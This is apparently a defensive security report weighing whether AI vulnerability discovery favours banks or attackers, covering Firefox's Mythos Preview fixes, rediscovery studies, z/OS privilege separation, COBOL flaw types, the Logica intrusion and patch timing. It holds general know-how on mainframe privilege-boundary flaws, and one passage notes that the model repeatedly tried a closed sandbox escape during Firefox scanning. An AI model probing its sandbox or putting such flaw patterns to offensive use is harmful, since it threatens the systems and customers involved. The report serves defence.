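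Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, makes the boldest version of this case in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026): "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Mozilla argues that attackers used to benefit from a gap between the flaws automated tools could find and those only an expert could find. An attacker could spend months of expert work on a single flaw, but no defender could match that effort across a whole browser. Mozilla has so far seen no kind of flaw that human experts can find and the AI model Mythos Preview cannot. It has also seen no flaw from the model that an elite researcher could not have found. If both observations hold, the gap has closed, and the number of flaws left to find is finite.

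An owner also has advantages over an attacker who uses the same AI model. It can scan new code before release, when no outsider has seen it. Murphy and Stone mention that Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and fixed it before the faulty code was released. The owner has the source code and a test system where a wrong guess does no damage. One fix can protect everyone who installs it, while each attacker has to find a flaw that hasn't been fixed.

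### Firefox as the best case

Firefox shows what a well-prepared owner can do. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 20 to 30 security fixes per month throughout 2025, 60 to 70 per month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Aldasoro and colleagues describe the April rise as sixfold, but April's total was at least fourteen times that of any month in 2025.

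Mythos Preview's first examination of the code led to 271 of the April fixes. Outsiders reported another 41 flaws. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself. It found about a third of these with Mythos Preview but fixed them in other releases, a third with other AI models, and a third with older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed input. By that breakdown, Mozilla found about 345 of the 423 flaws with AI.

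Mozilla's earlier attempts at AI code review, with models such as GPT-4, produced too many false reports. Its new system runs many copies of a model in parallel on disposable virtual machines, and each copy checks one file. When a copy flags a possible flaw, it writes a test case, which the system runs to see whether the browser fails. Staff then discard duplicates, rate the severity, write and test a fix, and ship it. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

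Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, which means that normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. It did not build exploits to check, and it says that one such flaw is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because the browser confines each site to a restricted process, or sandbox. In the logs, the model repeatedly tried a way out of the sandbox that Mozilla had already closed with a single change to the browser's architecture, which removed a whole family of possible flaws.

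### Whether the flaws are running out

The claim that defenders can win depends on depletion, meaning that each fix leaves noticeably fewer flaws behind. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla studied how fast people reported flaws in several widely used programs and found no clear sign that the supply was shrinking. If a program has thousands of flaws, fixing a few dozen makes little difference to an attacker, and each published fix may help attackers target users who have not installed it.

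Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They followed 15 versions of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its focus on security, over seven and a half years. Of the flaws reported in that time, 62 percent had been in the code since before the study began. Reports of these old flaws became less frequent, so the old code was improving. But the improvement was slow, because the median old flaw lasted at least 2.6 years.

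AI could compress those years into months, and Firefox is an early test. Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet found all of the browser's hidden flaws. In October, Firefox 158 fixed 77 flaws, according to eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026). Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167, of which Mozilla rated 108 high severity, according to the Japanese outlet Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). If both lists count every flaw separately, the two releases fixed 244. That is well below April's 423 but about eight times the highest monthly figure for 2025.

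However, the trend is hard to interpret. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla used to group many internally found memory flaws under one CVE number and now publishes an advisory for each. They warn that CVE counts alone do not measure security. Firefox has also released new versions faster since September, and better models may be finding flaws that earlier ones missed. Firefox still had undiscovered flaws at the end of October, but nobody can yet tell how many remain.

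Mozilla also acknowledges a risk that AI-written software will become too complex for people to understand, and flaws could then multiply as fast as AI finds them. An old core that changes little avoids that risk unless the bank adds large amounts of AI-written code. But it may start with more flaws than a browser, because few people have ever looked for them.

### When two parties find the same flaw

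Even if flaws are plentiful, a defender can disarm an attacker by finding the same ones. The rate at which a second party independently finds a known flaw is called the rediscovery rate, and it decides how much a defender's search is worth. Suppose again that a system has 20 flaws and that an attacker finds a share *a* of them. Let *r* be the share of the attacker's finds that the bank has also found and fixed:

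usable flaws = 20 × a × (1 − r)

Suppose each side finds half the flaws and the bank fixes all of its own. If the searches are independent, *r* is 50 percent and the attacker again has 5 usable flaws. If both sides use similar models that tend to find the same flaws, *r* might be 80 percent, which leaves 2. An attacker who searches where the bank's model is weak might lower *r* to 20 percent and have 8. Garfinkel and Dafoe's turning point, after which further investment helps defenders, therefore comes sooner when the two searches overlap more.

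Studies of human researchers found little overlap in the flaws they discovered. In 2017, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined more than 200 zero-days and found that an average of 6.9 years passed between the first private discovery and public disclosure, according to Defense Daily's report on the study. RAND estimated that outsiders would find and disclose only about 5.7 percent of a stockpile within a year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reported a higher rate. They studied more than 4,300 flaws, mostly from browsers and other open-source software, and found that two or more people discovered the same flaw within a year in 15 to 20 percent of cases. The difference probably reflects the samples, since RAND's flaws came from people who kept them for use in exploits, and such people prefer flaws that others will not find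 soon.

Rediscovery rates of that size do little harm to an attacker with a stockpile. Suppose the attacker holds ten flaws, any one of which is enough for a break-in, and defenders independently find and fix each one within a year with probability *p*. The chance that at least one flaw survives is 1 − p¹⁰. If *p* is 20 percent, at least one is almost certain to survive. At 90 percent, the attacker still has a 65 percent chance of keeping a usable flaw, and *p* must reach 99 percent before that chance falls to about 10 percent. An attack that needs several flaws together is much easier to disrupt, because fixing any one of them stops it. A chain of three flaws has a 51 percent chance of surviving the year if *p* is 20 percent, and a 30 percent chance if *p* is one third.

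The rates at which human researchers find the same flaws are probably out of date. Human researchers have different training and choose different parts of a program to study, whereas two people who give the same AI model the same file and instruction are much more likely to get the same answer. This overlap makes a defender's fix more valuable, but it also increases the danger from flaws the defender has found and not yet fixed. A contributor to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a discussion among open-source maintainers, noted that an honest second finder sends a duplicate report, while a hostile one may use the flaw during the weeks when the maintainers are keeping it secret.

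### Rediscovery by AI models

Maintainers in that discussion were already seeing more duplicates in spring 2026. Greg KH (2026), who helps run the Linux kernel project, wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of its valid security flaws were reported more than once. These are informal impressions from busy projects, and they leave out anyone who found a flaw but didn't report it. But duplicates have probably become more common, since Samba's third is well above Herr and colleagues' 15 to 20 percent and the kernel's duplicates arrived within days.

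In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) took 95 flaws that their company AISLE's AI system had found in open-source projects and tested whether ten inexpensive models could find them again. The best model found 65 in four passes. On average, a single pass found only 68 percent of what the same model found in four, so a defender who scanned once would have missed about a third of the flaws that model could find. One pass from each of four different models found about 68 flaws, slightly more than four passes of the best model, because the models missed partly different flaws.

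The researchers told the models which files to examine, which made the search easier than it would be in practice. The median model found 81 percent of the flaws in JavaScript but only 31 percent of those in C, the language of much system software. Because the results varied so much by language and the test included no COBOL, these rates may not apply to bank code.

In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) found much less overlap on harder flaws. They chose six that Mythos Preview had found, or very probably found, in system software, and gave three other models the file containing each flaw. Each model had three attempts per flaw, and only 6 of the 54 attempts identified the target. Five of those six were by GPT-5.5, which found one flaw in the FreeBSD operating system in all three attempts but never found four of the others when they were the target. The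 attempts were short and each could submit only one finding, so the study understates what a determined searcher could do. The paper labels one model Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists is dated May 2025 and belongs to the older Opus 4.

Both tests suggest that rediscovery depends strongly on the flaw. Almost any model will find the obvious ones, so an owner who scans promptly can deny them to many attackers. The owner's model may miss subtle flaws that an attacker's model finds. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split within single models. When a model scanned the same JavaScript code repeatedly, its findings that matched a reference list were stable, but its other findings varied greatly between runs. A bank that wants to find all the flaws in its code therefore needs repeated scans with several models, and it should not take one clean result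 as proof that the code is safe.

### How much the source code helps

Defenders have long counted on having the source code, the readable text that programmers write. Customers and attackers usually receive only the binary, the machine code that a computer runs. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well withholding the source code protects a program. They gave AI agents 12 parts of the Windows kernel without source code or any hint of where flaws might be. The agents could use a disassembler, which turns machine code into instructions an expert can follow, and could run test programs on an isolated copy of Windows.

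Seven models found flaws in all 12 parts of Windows they studied, and 146 of those flaws still crashed a version released nine months later. Running the models for all the experiments cost $53,500, or about $370 for each of the 146. A crash is not yet an exploit, and the 146 include some that an attacker could use only to stop the machine. Even so, the result shows that withholding source code no longer prevents people from finding flaws in a program they can copy and run.

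The same experiments show that more information about a program still helps in finding flaws. GPT-6 Sol found 37 percent fewer flaws without symbols, the labels that give functions readable names, and 67 percent fewer without the disassembler. The experiments also give little sign that the supply of flaws was running out. GPT-6 Sol found 43 new flaws in the last million tokens of its output budget, compared with 22 in the million before. One model's search also did not reliably find what another's did. In 77 of 110 cases in which a model found a zero-day, another model had already examined the same function and never reported a flaw in it.

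### The argument applied to bank code

The case that defenders gain is strongest for the bank's own COBOL, because the bank has the source code and an attacker usually has neither the source nor the binary. While that remains true, the bank can search for flaws at its own pace without an opponent searching the same code. New Zealand's NCSC says some organisations that write their own software are seeking to set up programmes for this kind of search. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a series of events in which the UK government tested the idea on its public code, which attackers can read too. The government plans to extend the work to closed-source systems, which are more like a bank's.

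But the bank gets no outside help. Nobody else will send it a duplicate report, and it has to pay for every scan. It also cannot copy Mozilla's method directly. Many browser flaws corrupt memory and cause a crash, which is an automatic sign that the model was right. A flaw in a bank's COBOL may instead be an error in the business rules. For example, a program that releases a payment without the required second approval will run normally. To recognise that mistake, an AI model or a reviewer has to know what the bank intended, and at many banks the people who knew have left.

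With open-source components, both sides have the source code, and the rediscovery rate matters most. Banks benefit because other people search for the flaws and one fix serves everybody. Attackers benefit from any delay between the discovery of a flaw and the installation of its fix. UK Finance (2026), the trade body for British banks, notes that Anthropic had identified 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source software and disclosed 1,596 of them, so finding was already far ahead of fixing. Attackers do not yet seem to favour flaws found by AI. CyberScoop reports that the security company VulnCheck identified 1,061 such flaws in the first half of 2026 and that attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3 percent), about the same rate as for flaws in general.

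The provider of a packaged core has the source code, but the bank often does not. The bank may therefore be unable to scan the software its accounts depend on, and has to trust that the provider has done so. A provider that scans thoroughly can protect hundreds of banks with one programme of work, which is the strongest form of the owner's advantage. An attacker who obtains a copy of the package could search the binary, as the agents in Kim and colleagues' test did. If the provider runs the core on its own machines, the attacker would first have to break in to get the binary. Attackers could search z/OS in much the same way, since IBM supplies the binary to every customer. However, mainframe programs use a different instruction set from the Windows code in that test, and nobody has published a comparable measurement for them.

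Mozilla controls nearly everything it needs to fix Firefox, so it can find a flaw, change the code and publish a new version without asking anyone else. Fixing a flaw in a bank's core may require work from IBM, another vendor and the bank's own programmers, and each may have to test the others' changes. Mozilla also built its AI system on automated tests and fuzzing tools it had developed over years. Old cores rarely have tests as complete, so a bank must often build them before it can trust a large number of fixes. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, a 2026 paper on the economics of finding flaws, argues that the bottleneck now includes checking, patching and shipping, as well as finding flaws.

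The last difference is how fixes are delivered. Firefox updates itself on most users' computers, and Mozilla keeps the details of a fixed flaw private until most of them have the new version. Fixes to a bank's core must wait for approvals and planned maintenance windows. CyberScoop quotes the argument that such delays will favour attackers in the short term, because security will depend more on how quickly fixes get into production.

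## The case that the mainframe core is not the likely way in

An attacker may not need a flaw in the core to move a bank's money. The core acts on requests from the bank's own web servers, middleware and staff accounts. An intruder who takes over one of these can send an ordinary request, such as the $50 payment, and the core will process it. Many mainframe specialists therefore expect attacks to come through web services, stolen credentials, remote access and suppliers. They argue that z/OS is a closed platform with strict separation of privileges, that outsiders have few known flaws to study, and that IBM shows its security fixes only to vetted customers. If they are right, a bank gains more from guarding the routes to its core than from searching the core's code for flaws.

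### The systems around the core

Wilson (2026), in *The bill for technical debt just came due*, argues that modern attacks rarely target z/OS directly. Wilson is technical director of Vertali, which sells mainframe services, and he worries about the connections to the mainframe. His examples are an API (an interface through which one program calls another) whose "temporary" login arrangement dates from 2016, service accounts with far more authority than they need, and trusted links that let an intruder move from an ordinary server onto the mainframe.

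Whitbourne, writing for the software company BMC in *Don’t Let “Inherent Mainframe Security” Make You Complacent About Mythos*, gives a similar list and adds compromised development tools. In *AI and Mainframe Security*, written for the mainframe software company Virtel, Maunier and Quartier (2026) warn that some organisations still run TN3270, the old protocol staff use to log on to mainframes, without encryption. Each company sells products or services for the weak points its staff describe, and none of the three articles counts break-ins to mainframes.

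Some people with no mainframe product to sell agree. Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at the small US bank Bankwell, said in American Banker's *'Knock on wood'* that banks are exposed through their core processors, digital banking providers and loan origination platforms. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called banks "rather well-protected" but said this was not true of everything they rely on. FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share threat information, has also focused on suppliers. Its *Sector Risk Advisory* tells firms that have not fully adopted AI detection to be ready to explain their security controls.

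Hildebrand's list shows that this view is weaker for a bank that rents its core. The supplier and the core are then the same target, so an attacker who gets in through the supplier may already be close to the systems that hold the accounts.

### How z/OS separates privileges

People who argue that the mainframe is secure have good technical grounds. z/OS keeps ordinary programs apart from privileged ones, and the processor enforces much of the separation. *Building Cyber Resilient Interfaces in z/OS*, a 2026 slide deck by Swift, an IBM security engineer, describes the main barriers. An ordinary program runs in "problem state", while a privileged one runs in "supervisor state", where it can use instructions that control the whole machine. Programs and areas of memory also have keys numbered from 0 to 15. Keys 0 to 7 belong to the system, and a program with a user key cannot overwrite memory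 that has a system key.

A program can also gain these powers if it is marked as authorised and comes from a library the bank has approved for the purpose. A separate security product, often IBM's RACF, controls which users may open a file or start a transaction. IBM promises to fix any reported flaw in a supported release that lets an unauthorised program get past these barriers.

A bank's COBOL programs normally run without system privileges, so an intruder who exploits a flaw in one of them should not gain control of the whole machine. The intruder may still be able to steal money, because a program that posts payments can post a false one without those privileges.

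Outsiders also find z/OS hard to study. IBM does not publish the source code, and running the system requires a licence and expensive hardware. Charles, who posts on a mailing list for users of IBM systems, supposed in April 2026 that z/OS was not especially at risk from Mythos because it is closed source.

### IBM's rule of secrecy

IBM adds another barrier by keeping the details of z/OS flaws confidential. According to its May 2026 FAQ, an employee who wants to see the security portal must apply by name. IBM then checks that the employer has a mainframe and a licence for its operating system, and asks the employee's managers to accept the confidentiality terms. It repeats the check every year. It refuses shared accounts, and access ends when the employee leaves the company.

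The restrictions also apply inside the bank. The person who installs the fixes should receive only a list of them, without the severity scores. IBM's support staff will not confirm or deny that a flaw exists. Where IBM manages a customer's mainframe, the customer's change records identify a security fix only by a neutral code number.

IBM gives several reasons for not publishing the details of flaws. It can reach every licensed customer directly. The workloads are so important that an attack could severely damage a customer's business. In some cases a customer reported the flaw, and publishing the details could put that customer at risk. IBM also wants to keep the information from hostile insiders. It says many of its customers prefer this arrangement, and that the most security-conscious among them helped design the portal.

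IBM treats faults that damage data differently, announcing them quickly to everyone so that customers can protect their records. This follows from IBM's reasoning, because no attacker is waiting to exploit a data fault.

The policy probably slows attackers down. Without a public description, an attacker would first have to obtain the update and work out which of its many changes concern security. Even a few weeks' delay would help a bank that installs fixes once a quarter.

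### The case against secrecy

Without a public record, outsiders who have to judge the risk, such as insurers, researchers and smaller business partners, cannot tell how quickly IBM fixes serious z/OS flaws or compare the system with Linux.

Secrecy also reduces the number of people who check the fixes. IBM denies portal access to people who use emulators to run z/OS on ordinary computers, because they do not have a licensed mainframe. This excludes some independent researchers who might notice an incomplete fix. When Microsoft's 2025 patch for SharePoint missed a related flaw, attackers found it first, but outsiders at least knew where to look. Checking z/OS fixes for such gaps depends on IBM and its customers.

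Insiders also remain a problem. Every registered employee at every customer can read the notices, and a confidentiality agreement does little to stop someone who intends to commit a crime. Many more people have access to the software itself, and a dishonest system programmer, or an intruder who has stolen a copy of z/OS, can search it for flaws without access to the portal.

The most serious objection is that IBM has to send out its security fixes, and an attacker who obtains the changed code can study it like any other patch. IBM includes these fixes in the same recommended bundles as its other important updates, and the code reaches many customers. The data that identifies the security fixes is confidential. Since October 2025, electronic orders from registered portal users have automatically included that data, while other customers' orders arrive without it.

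AI has probably made it easier to sort through unlabelled changes in machine code. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview can reverse-engineer closed-source software and turn known flaws into exploits before most users have installed the patch. Kim and colleagues' Windows tests support this. IBM's head start has almost certainly shrunk, but without such tests on z/OS, how much of it remains is unknown.

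### Flaws in privileged system code

Swift writes that it takes one line of code to compromise all security on a z/OS system. The weak point is the boundary between ordinary programs and privileged routines. Ordinary programs constantly need services that only privileged routines can perform, so z/OS has to let them call those routines. The danger arises when a routine uses what its caller provides without checking it.

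Swift lists six patterns. In the simplest, a programmer mistakenly leaves a routine meant only for privileged callers open to everyone. In the second, the caller supplies a memory address and the routine uses it with its own system privileges, so it may read or overwrite memory that the caller cannot access. The third is the same, except that the address is contained within other data the caller supplies. In the fourth, a routine accepts a false version of one of its own internal records. In the last two, the routine fails to check the length of some data or the position of an item in a list.

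The usual remedy for an untrusted address is to have the processor apply the caller's memory limits. The routine temporarily switches to the caller's key, or uses a special copying instruction with the same effect, and the access fails if the caller had no right to that memory. The programmer still has to check the length, because a routine that copies more data than its own storage can hold will overwrite whatever is next to it.

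Some of these mistakes are very old. Swift describes one under the heading "This code is older than you are and no one complained about it." A long-running program lacked a check for an empty value. The program usually crashed and recovered, so the flaw looked harmless, but in some circumstances the program could overwrite protected memory. IBM's engineers therefore treat a crash in privileged code as a possible security flaw and ask whether the same fault could happen without a crash.

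Most of these patterns are memory errors. They resemble the flaws that AI models already find in browsers and in the Windows kernel, and a crash often confirms a finding. An attacker with a copy of z/OS and a machine to test it on may therefore find IBM's own layer easier to search with AI than the bank's COBOL.

### Loose settings

A bank can undo the separation of privileges through its own settings. For example, if too many employees can change an approved library, any of them could add a program that runs with system powers. A service account may still have rights it needed for a project years ago. Kiuwan's *Application Security Guide for COBOL* (2026), from a company that sells code scanners, warns that administrators sometimes switch off a faulty access check to let staff back in and never switch it on again.

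A bad setting has no CVE number, and no supplier will issue a patch for it. IBM offers an open-source scanner, m-RAY, that checks a mainframe's configuration, but a human tester still has to ask the bank whether each person's access is appropriate. AI could speed up the configuration check considerably, but reviewing access depends on knowing which access each person needs.

Published figures on how common such problems are come from sellers. Rocket Software's *What Mythos Can’t See* claims that every assessment with the company's own scanning product has found issues. This is plausible, because almost any thorough review of a large system finds something, but it does not show how many of the issues an attacker could use. Rocket also claims that more than 91 percent of mainframe organisations have suffered a security compromise in the past five years, but it gives no source and does not say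 what counts as a compromise.

### Flaws in the bank's COBOL

COBOL programs store lists of values in tables and look up entries by number, or index. Suppose a table has 12 entries, one for each month, and a faulty input makes the program look up entry 13. Unless something checks the index, the program will use whatever data follows the table in memory. It may read a meaningless amount or overwrite a neighbouring field, such as a balance. IBM's COBOL compiler can add a check to every such lookup but does not do so by default, and many organisations have left the checks off to save processing time.

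A program that builds a database query by pasting in whatever the user typed is also at risk, because the database may treat part of that text as a command. The remedy is to set the query's structure in advance and pass the user's text separately as a value. Kiuwan calls this flaw one of the most common in COBOL applications but gives no figures. The claim may be too strong for mainframe banking, where many COBOL programs contain fixed queries that the database prepares beforehand. The programs to check first are those that assemble queries while they run.

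A missing permission check may be the most dangerous fault for a bank. CICS can check whether a user may start a transaction, but it can't check whether a particular clerk should change a particular customer's limit unless the bank has written that rule into a program. Older programs often had no such rule, because only people at terminals in the bank's own offices could reach them. That stopped being true when the bank connected the same programs to a web service. Uwe Graf, a reader who replied to Wilson's article, mentions missing authorisation checks among the faults of old COBOL applications, along with passwords written into the code and shared user accounts.

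Copied code makes all of these harder to repair. Bank programmers have often reused routines by copying them, so a team that fixes a flaw in one copy may leave it in others.

Automatic scanners can check COBOL for some kinds of flaws. Snyk, which sells such scanners, now offers 15 security rules for COBOL, covering cryptography, injection, secrets in the code and error handling. Those four subjects do not include missing permission checks.

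### How well AI models handle COBOL

No one has published a measurement of how well a frontier model finds security flaws in a bank's COBOL or in z/OS. The available studies test related skills, mostly with outdated models.

AI models have had little COBOL to learn from, because companies keep most of it private. Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *COBOL-Coder*, collected 40,829 different COBOL files from the public code site GitHub, but only 31,492 of them would compile after automatic repairs. These came to about 38 million tokens, whereas developers train general coding models on trillions. The researchers then trained their own model on this material and on programs translated from Java. It wrote a correct program at the first attempt on 49 percent of the tasks in a standard COBOL test, compared with 16 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to what attackers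 can use today. An earlier project, *XMainframe* (2024), also built a specialised model and tested it on answering questions about mainframes and summarising COBOL code.

Finding flaws in code is more like reading it than writing it. In *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026), Maharaj, Menon and colleagues at IBM Research asked models questions about two real COBOL systems: the public code that calculates US Medicare payments to hospitals, and an internal IBM system that uses CICS for high-volume transactions. On multiple-choice questions about the Medicare code, with four options each, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 98 percent of the time on the shortest extracts. On open questions, it scored 62 percent on the shortest extracts and 32 percent on extracts of 512,000 tokens. The models answered between 36 and 55 percent of the open questions about the internal IBM system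 correctly.

Those open questions are the better guide to security work, because attackers have to find flaws without a list of options. However, the newest models in the study came from 2025, and another AI model graded the open answers.

The models of early 2026 also had difficulty repairing faults in COBOL. Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes (2026) tested AI agents on old programming languages in *Legacy-Bench*, a study for Factory, which sells such agents. The best model passed 34.8 percent of the COBOL tasks. COBOL tasks made up 46 percent of the benchmark but 70 percent (31 of 44) of the tasks that no model solved.

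The researchers blame silent errors. In one payroll task, an agent calculated a health deduction of $275 instead of $125. The program compiled, ran and produced tidy output, so the agent had no sign that anything was wrong, and it passed 24 of 29 hidden tests. Java programs, by contrast, tend to fail with an error message that shows the agent where to look. Tchourakov and colleagues only approximated CICS and other mainframe software, so a real system could be harder still.

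Newer models are probably much better. Judging by the October averages in Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed about 70 percent of the hidden tests on the COBOL part, which involves rewriting ten programs in Java. That figure counts individual tests, whereas Legacy-Bench required a program to pass all of its tests, so comparing the two does not directly measure progress. Also, some of the ten programs were synthetic.

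A bank can't rely on these scores for protection. A model that understands only half of a system may still notice one missing check, and an attacker can ignore the model's mistakes. But the attacker first has to work out which findings are real. That is easier for the bank, which has its own data layouts, its settings and a working copy of the system.

### What frontier models have examined

American Banker quotes Alenka Grealish, an analyst at the research firm Celent, as saying that advanced models such as Mythos can read COBOL and quickly work out how to compromise it, though she cited no test. Graf argues that Wilson's article applies results from open-source software to mainframe code without concrete evidence. A CICS application that has grown over decades has its own data formats and security rules, and he expects even a powerful model to struggle without that context. Wilson conceded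 the point about evidence but replied that he worries most about programs whose limits nobody at the bank remembers.

Large banks may know more than they have published. JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley said in spring 2026 that they were testing Mythos Preview. ARY News' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* reports that Wall Street banks found the model expert at combining minor weaknesses into a serious one. Neither JPMorgan nor Morgan Stanley has said publicly whether its tests included mainframe code.

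IBM's statements are also less specific than they may appear. The company joined Project Glasswing, and its security executive Jamie Thomas wrote that it had applied models including Mythos Preview "across our defenses". In the same article, IBM says it uses AI to analyse vulnerabilities, decide which to fix first, test software and coordinate its response. It says it has also been hardening its own products and contributing fixes to open-source projects, but it does not name z/OS. Loomis (2026), the head of IBM's mainframe software business, announced three new tools for the platform in June and said they complement the company's work with Project Glasswing, but she did not say that anyone had run Mythos Preview on z/OS.

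IBM may well have used Mythos to search z/OS for flaws, since z/OS is among its most important products and it has the source code. If the search found any, IBM's policy would keep them off the public record. Anthropic probably wouldn't publish them either, because it withholds details of unpatched flaws, and in April over 99 percent of the flaws it had found were unpatched. The lack of published z/OS flaws from Mythos is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

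Banks should not rely on Rocket Software's claim that Mythos cannot analyze mainframe binaries or closed-source products. Rocket sells a scanner for those binaries and reports no test of Mythos on them. The claim also conflicts with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview's work on closed-source software.

### The intrusion at Logica

The documented counterexample happened in Sweden in 2012, years before AI models could have helped. Intruders broke into mainframes that the IT services company Logica ran for customers including the Swedish tax authority. They used working logins, copied the file of user accounts and cracked many of the passwords. Security researchers who later studied the case linked it to two flaws in IBM's products for z/OS. A flaw in a web server let an outsider run commands, and a flaw in the network management program NetView let a user gain higher privileges.

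In 2013, a Swedish court convicted Gottfrid Svartholm Warg, a founder of the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay, of the Logica intrusion. It also convicted him of breaking into the bank Nordea's mainframes and trying to transfer money from customers' accounts. An appeal court upheld the Logica conviction but cleared him of the Nordea charges because it could not rule out that someone else had controlled his computer. In 2014, a Danish court convicted him of a similar intrusion into mainframes that held police records and were run by the company CSC.

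The Logica case partly supports the view that the core is not the way in. The victim was a supplier, and the intruders relied heavily on stolen logins. But they also found and used flaws, without AI, in software that few outsiders had studied, on a platform reputed to be almost impossible to break into.

A simple calculation shows how the two kinds of weakness interact. Let *b* be the chance that an intruder breaks into a system near the core. Let *c* be the chance that the intruder then finds a login or trusted link that the core accepts, and *f* the chance of finding a usable flaw in the mainframe's own software. If *c* and *f* are independent:

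chance of reaching the accounts = b × [1 − (1 − c) × (1 − f)]

If *b* is 20 percent, *c* is 50 percent and *f* is 5 percent, all invented values, the intruder's chance is 10.5 percent. Removing every flaw in the mainframe's software lowers it only to 10 percent, while tightening logins and links until *c* is 5 percent lowers it to about 2 percent. With these values, the specialists are right to concentrate on the mainframe's surroundings. If AI raises *f* to 40 percent before any of this work is done, the chance becomes 14 percent, and the same tightening of logins and links lowers it only to 8.6 percent. The specialists' advice therefore weakens as flaws in the core become easier to find.

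### Bank breaches in 2026

No public report describes a 2026 bank breach in which attackers reached a core banking system through a newly found flaw. American Banker describes break-ins to mainframes and older cores as rare and gives no examples. The AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC described in November relied on known weaknesses, as the specialists would expect.

This record is reassuring but incomplete. After a break-in, a bank may have to tell its supervisor and customers, but it seldom publishes how the attackers got in. If they used an unknown flaw in z/OS, the bank would report it to IBM, and IBM would send its customers a fix without telling anyone else what had happened.

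## The case for containing attacks rather than racing to patch

A bank may never learn whether attackers have found an unknown flaw in its core software, but it can limit what they could do with one. Some security specialists therefore want banks to put more effort into containment, which means keeping a break-in small and recovering from it quickly. They expect some flaws to be open at any moment, however fast a bank patches. No patch exists for a zero-day, and a flaw in the bank's own COBOL can't be fixed until the bank's staff notice it. The specialists also worry that hurried changes will cause the outages that banks' slow procedures are meant to prevent.

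FS-ISAC's *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) argues that AI-assisted attacks move faster than human response teams, so a bank that relies on detecting and then repairing will fall behind. Barriers planned in advance limit the damage before the team has assembled. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a BIS paper, cites a figure from the security company CrowdStrike that in 2025 criminals took 29 minutes on average to get from the first machine they entered to others on the same network.

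How far a bank should prioritize containing attacks over patching quickly depends on how often quick patches do harm and how well containment works against an intruder with a capable AI model.

### When to install a patch

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, tried to calculate the best day to install a patch by comparing two dangers. A new patch may be faulty, but other customers install it and report problems, so this danger falls as the days pass. Meanwhile the danger of an attack rises, because knowledge of the flaw spreads and attackers share tools for exploiting it. The paper's rule is to install the patch on the first day when:

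chance of a faulty patch × cost of recovering from it + cost of installing ≤ chance of a breach × cost of recovering from it

The researchers studied 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001 to estimate the chance of a faulty patch. Suppliers had issued patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or about 18 percent. Half of the warnings about these 20 came more than 17 days after release, and the latest came after 500 days. New warnings became noticeably rarer after about 10 days and again after about 30, so the researchers recommended patching at one of those two points.

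That recommendation uses only half of the model, because the researchers had no usable figures for the chance of an attack. The 10 and 30 days reflect only how quickly people noticed faulty patches, and a revised patch did not necessarily break anything. Shostack, one of the paper's authors, wrote on a security mailing list that the group had not examined how severe the faults were. He added that administrators remember bad patches and forget the ones that work. If so, experienced staff may well overestimate the danger of patching.

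An invented example with both dangers in it shows how much the risk of attack matters. Suppose a patch has a 5 percent chance of causing an outage that costs 10 units, and that this chance halves with every 7 days of waiting. A breach costs 100 units, and *r* is the daily risk of one while the flaw is open. The expected cost of waiting *t* days is:

expected cost = 10 × 0.05 × 2^(−t/7) + 100 × r × t

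| Days of waiting | Expected cost at 0.01% attack risk a day | Expected cost at 0.05% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| 45 | 0.46 | 2.26 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 4.50 |

If the risk of attack is 0.01 percent a day, the cost is lowest when the bank waits about 16 days to install the patch. At 0.05 percent, each day of waiting increases the risk of attack by more than it reduces the risk from the patch, so the bank should install it at once. At the lower risk, a bank with quarterly releases, which holds a patch for 45 days on average, does slightly better than one that patches immediately, but at the higher risk it does four and a half times worse.

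If installing the patch costs nothing, Beattie and colleagues' rule, which is to patch on the day when the two expected costs are equal, gives about 13 days and 6 days for the same figures. The total is lowest when one cost is falling exactly as fast as the other is rising, which would be the same day only by coincidence. The paper's statement that the rule minimises the total risk is therefore not generally true.

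The best delay also depends on the system. A bad patch on one of many web servers may cost less than 10 units, while one that stops the core may cost far more. If that outage costs 50 units, the best delay at 0.05 percent a day is again 16 days. A bank can therefore have good reason to patch its internet-facing servers immediately and its core more carefully, even when the flaws are equally dangerous.

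Waiting to install a patch helps only if others install it first and find its faults. Beattie and colleagues concede in a footnote that their advice to wait would work much less well if everyone followed it. Many companies install a patch for a popular open-source component within days, but only mainframe customers install IBM's fixes for z/OS, and only the bank installs a fix to its own COBOL. The bank learns nothing by waiting 16 days to install that fix. It has to test the fix on a copy of the system, and any delay after that only adds risk.

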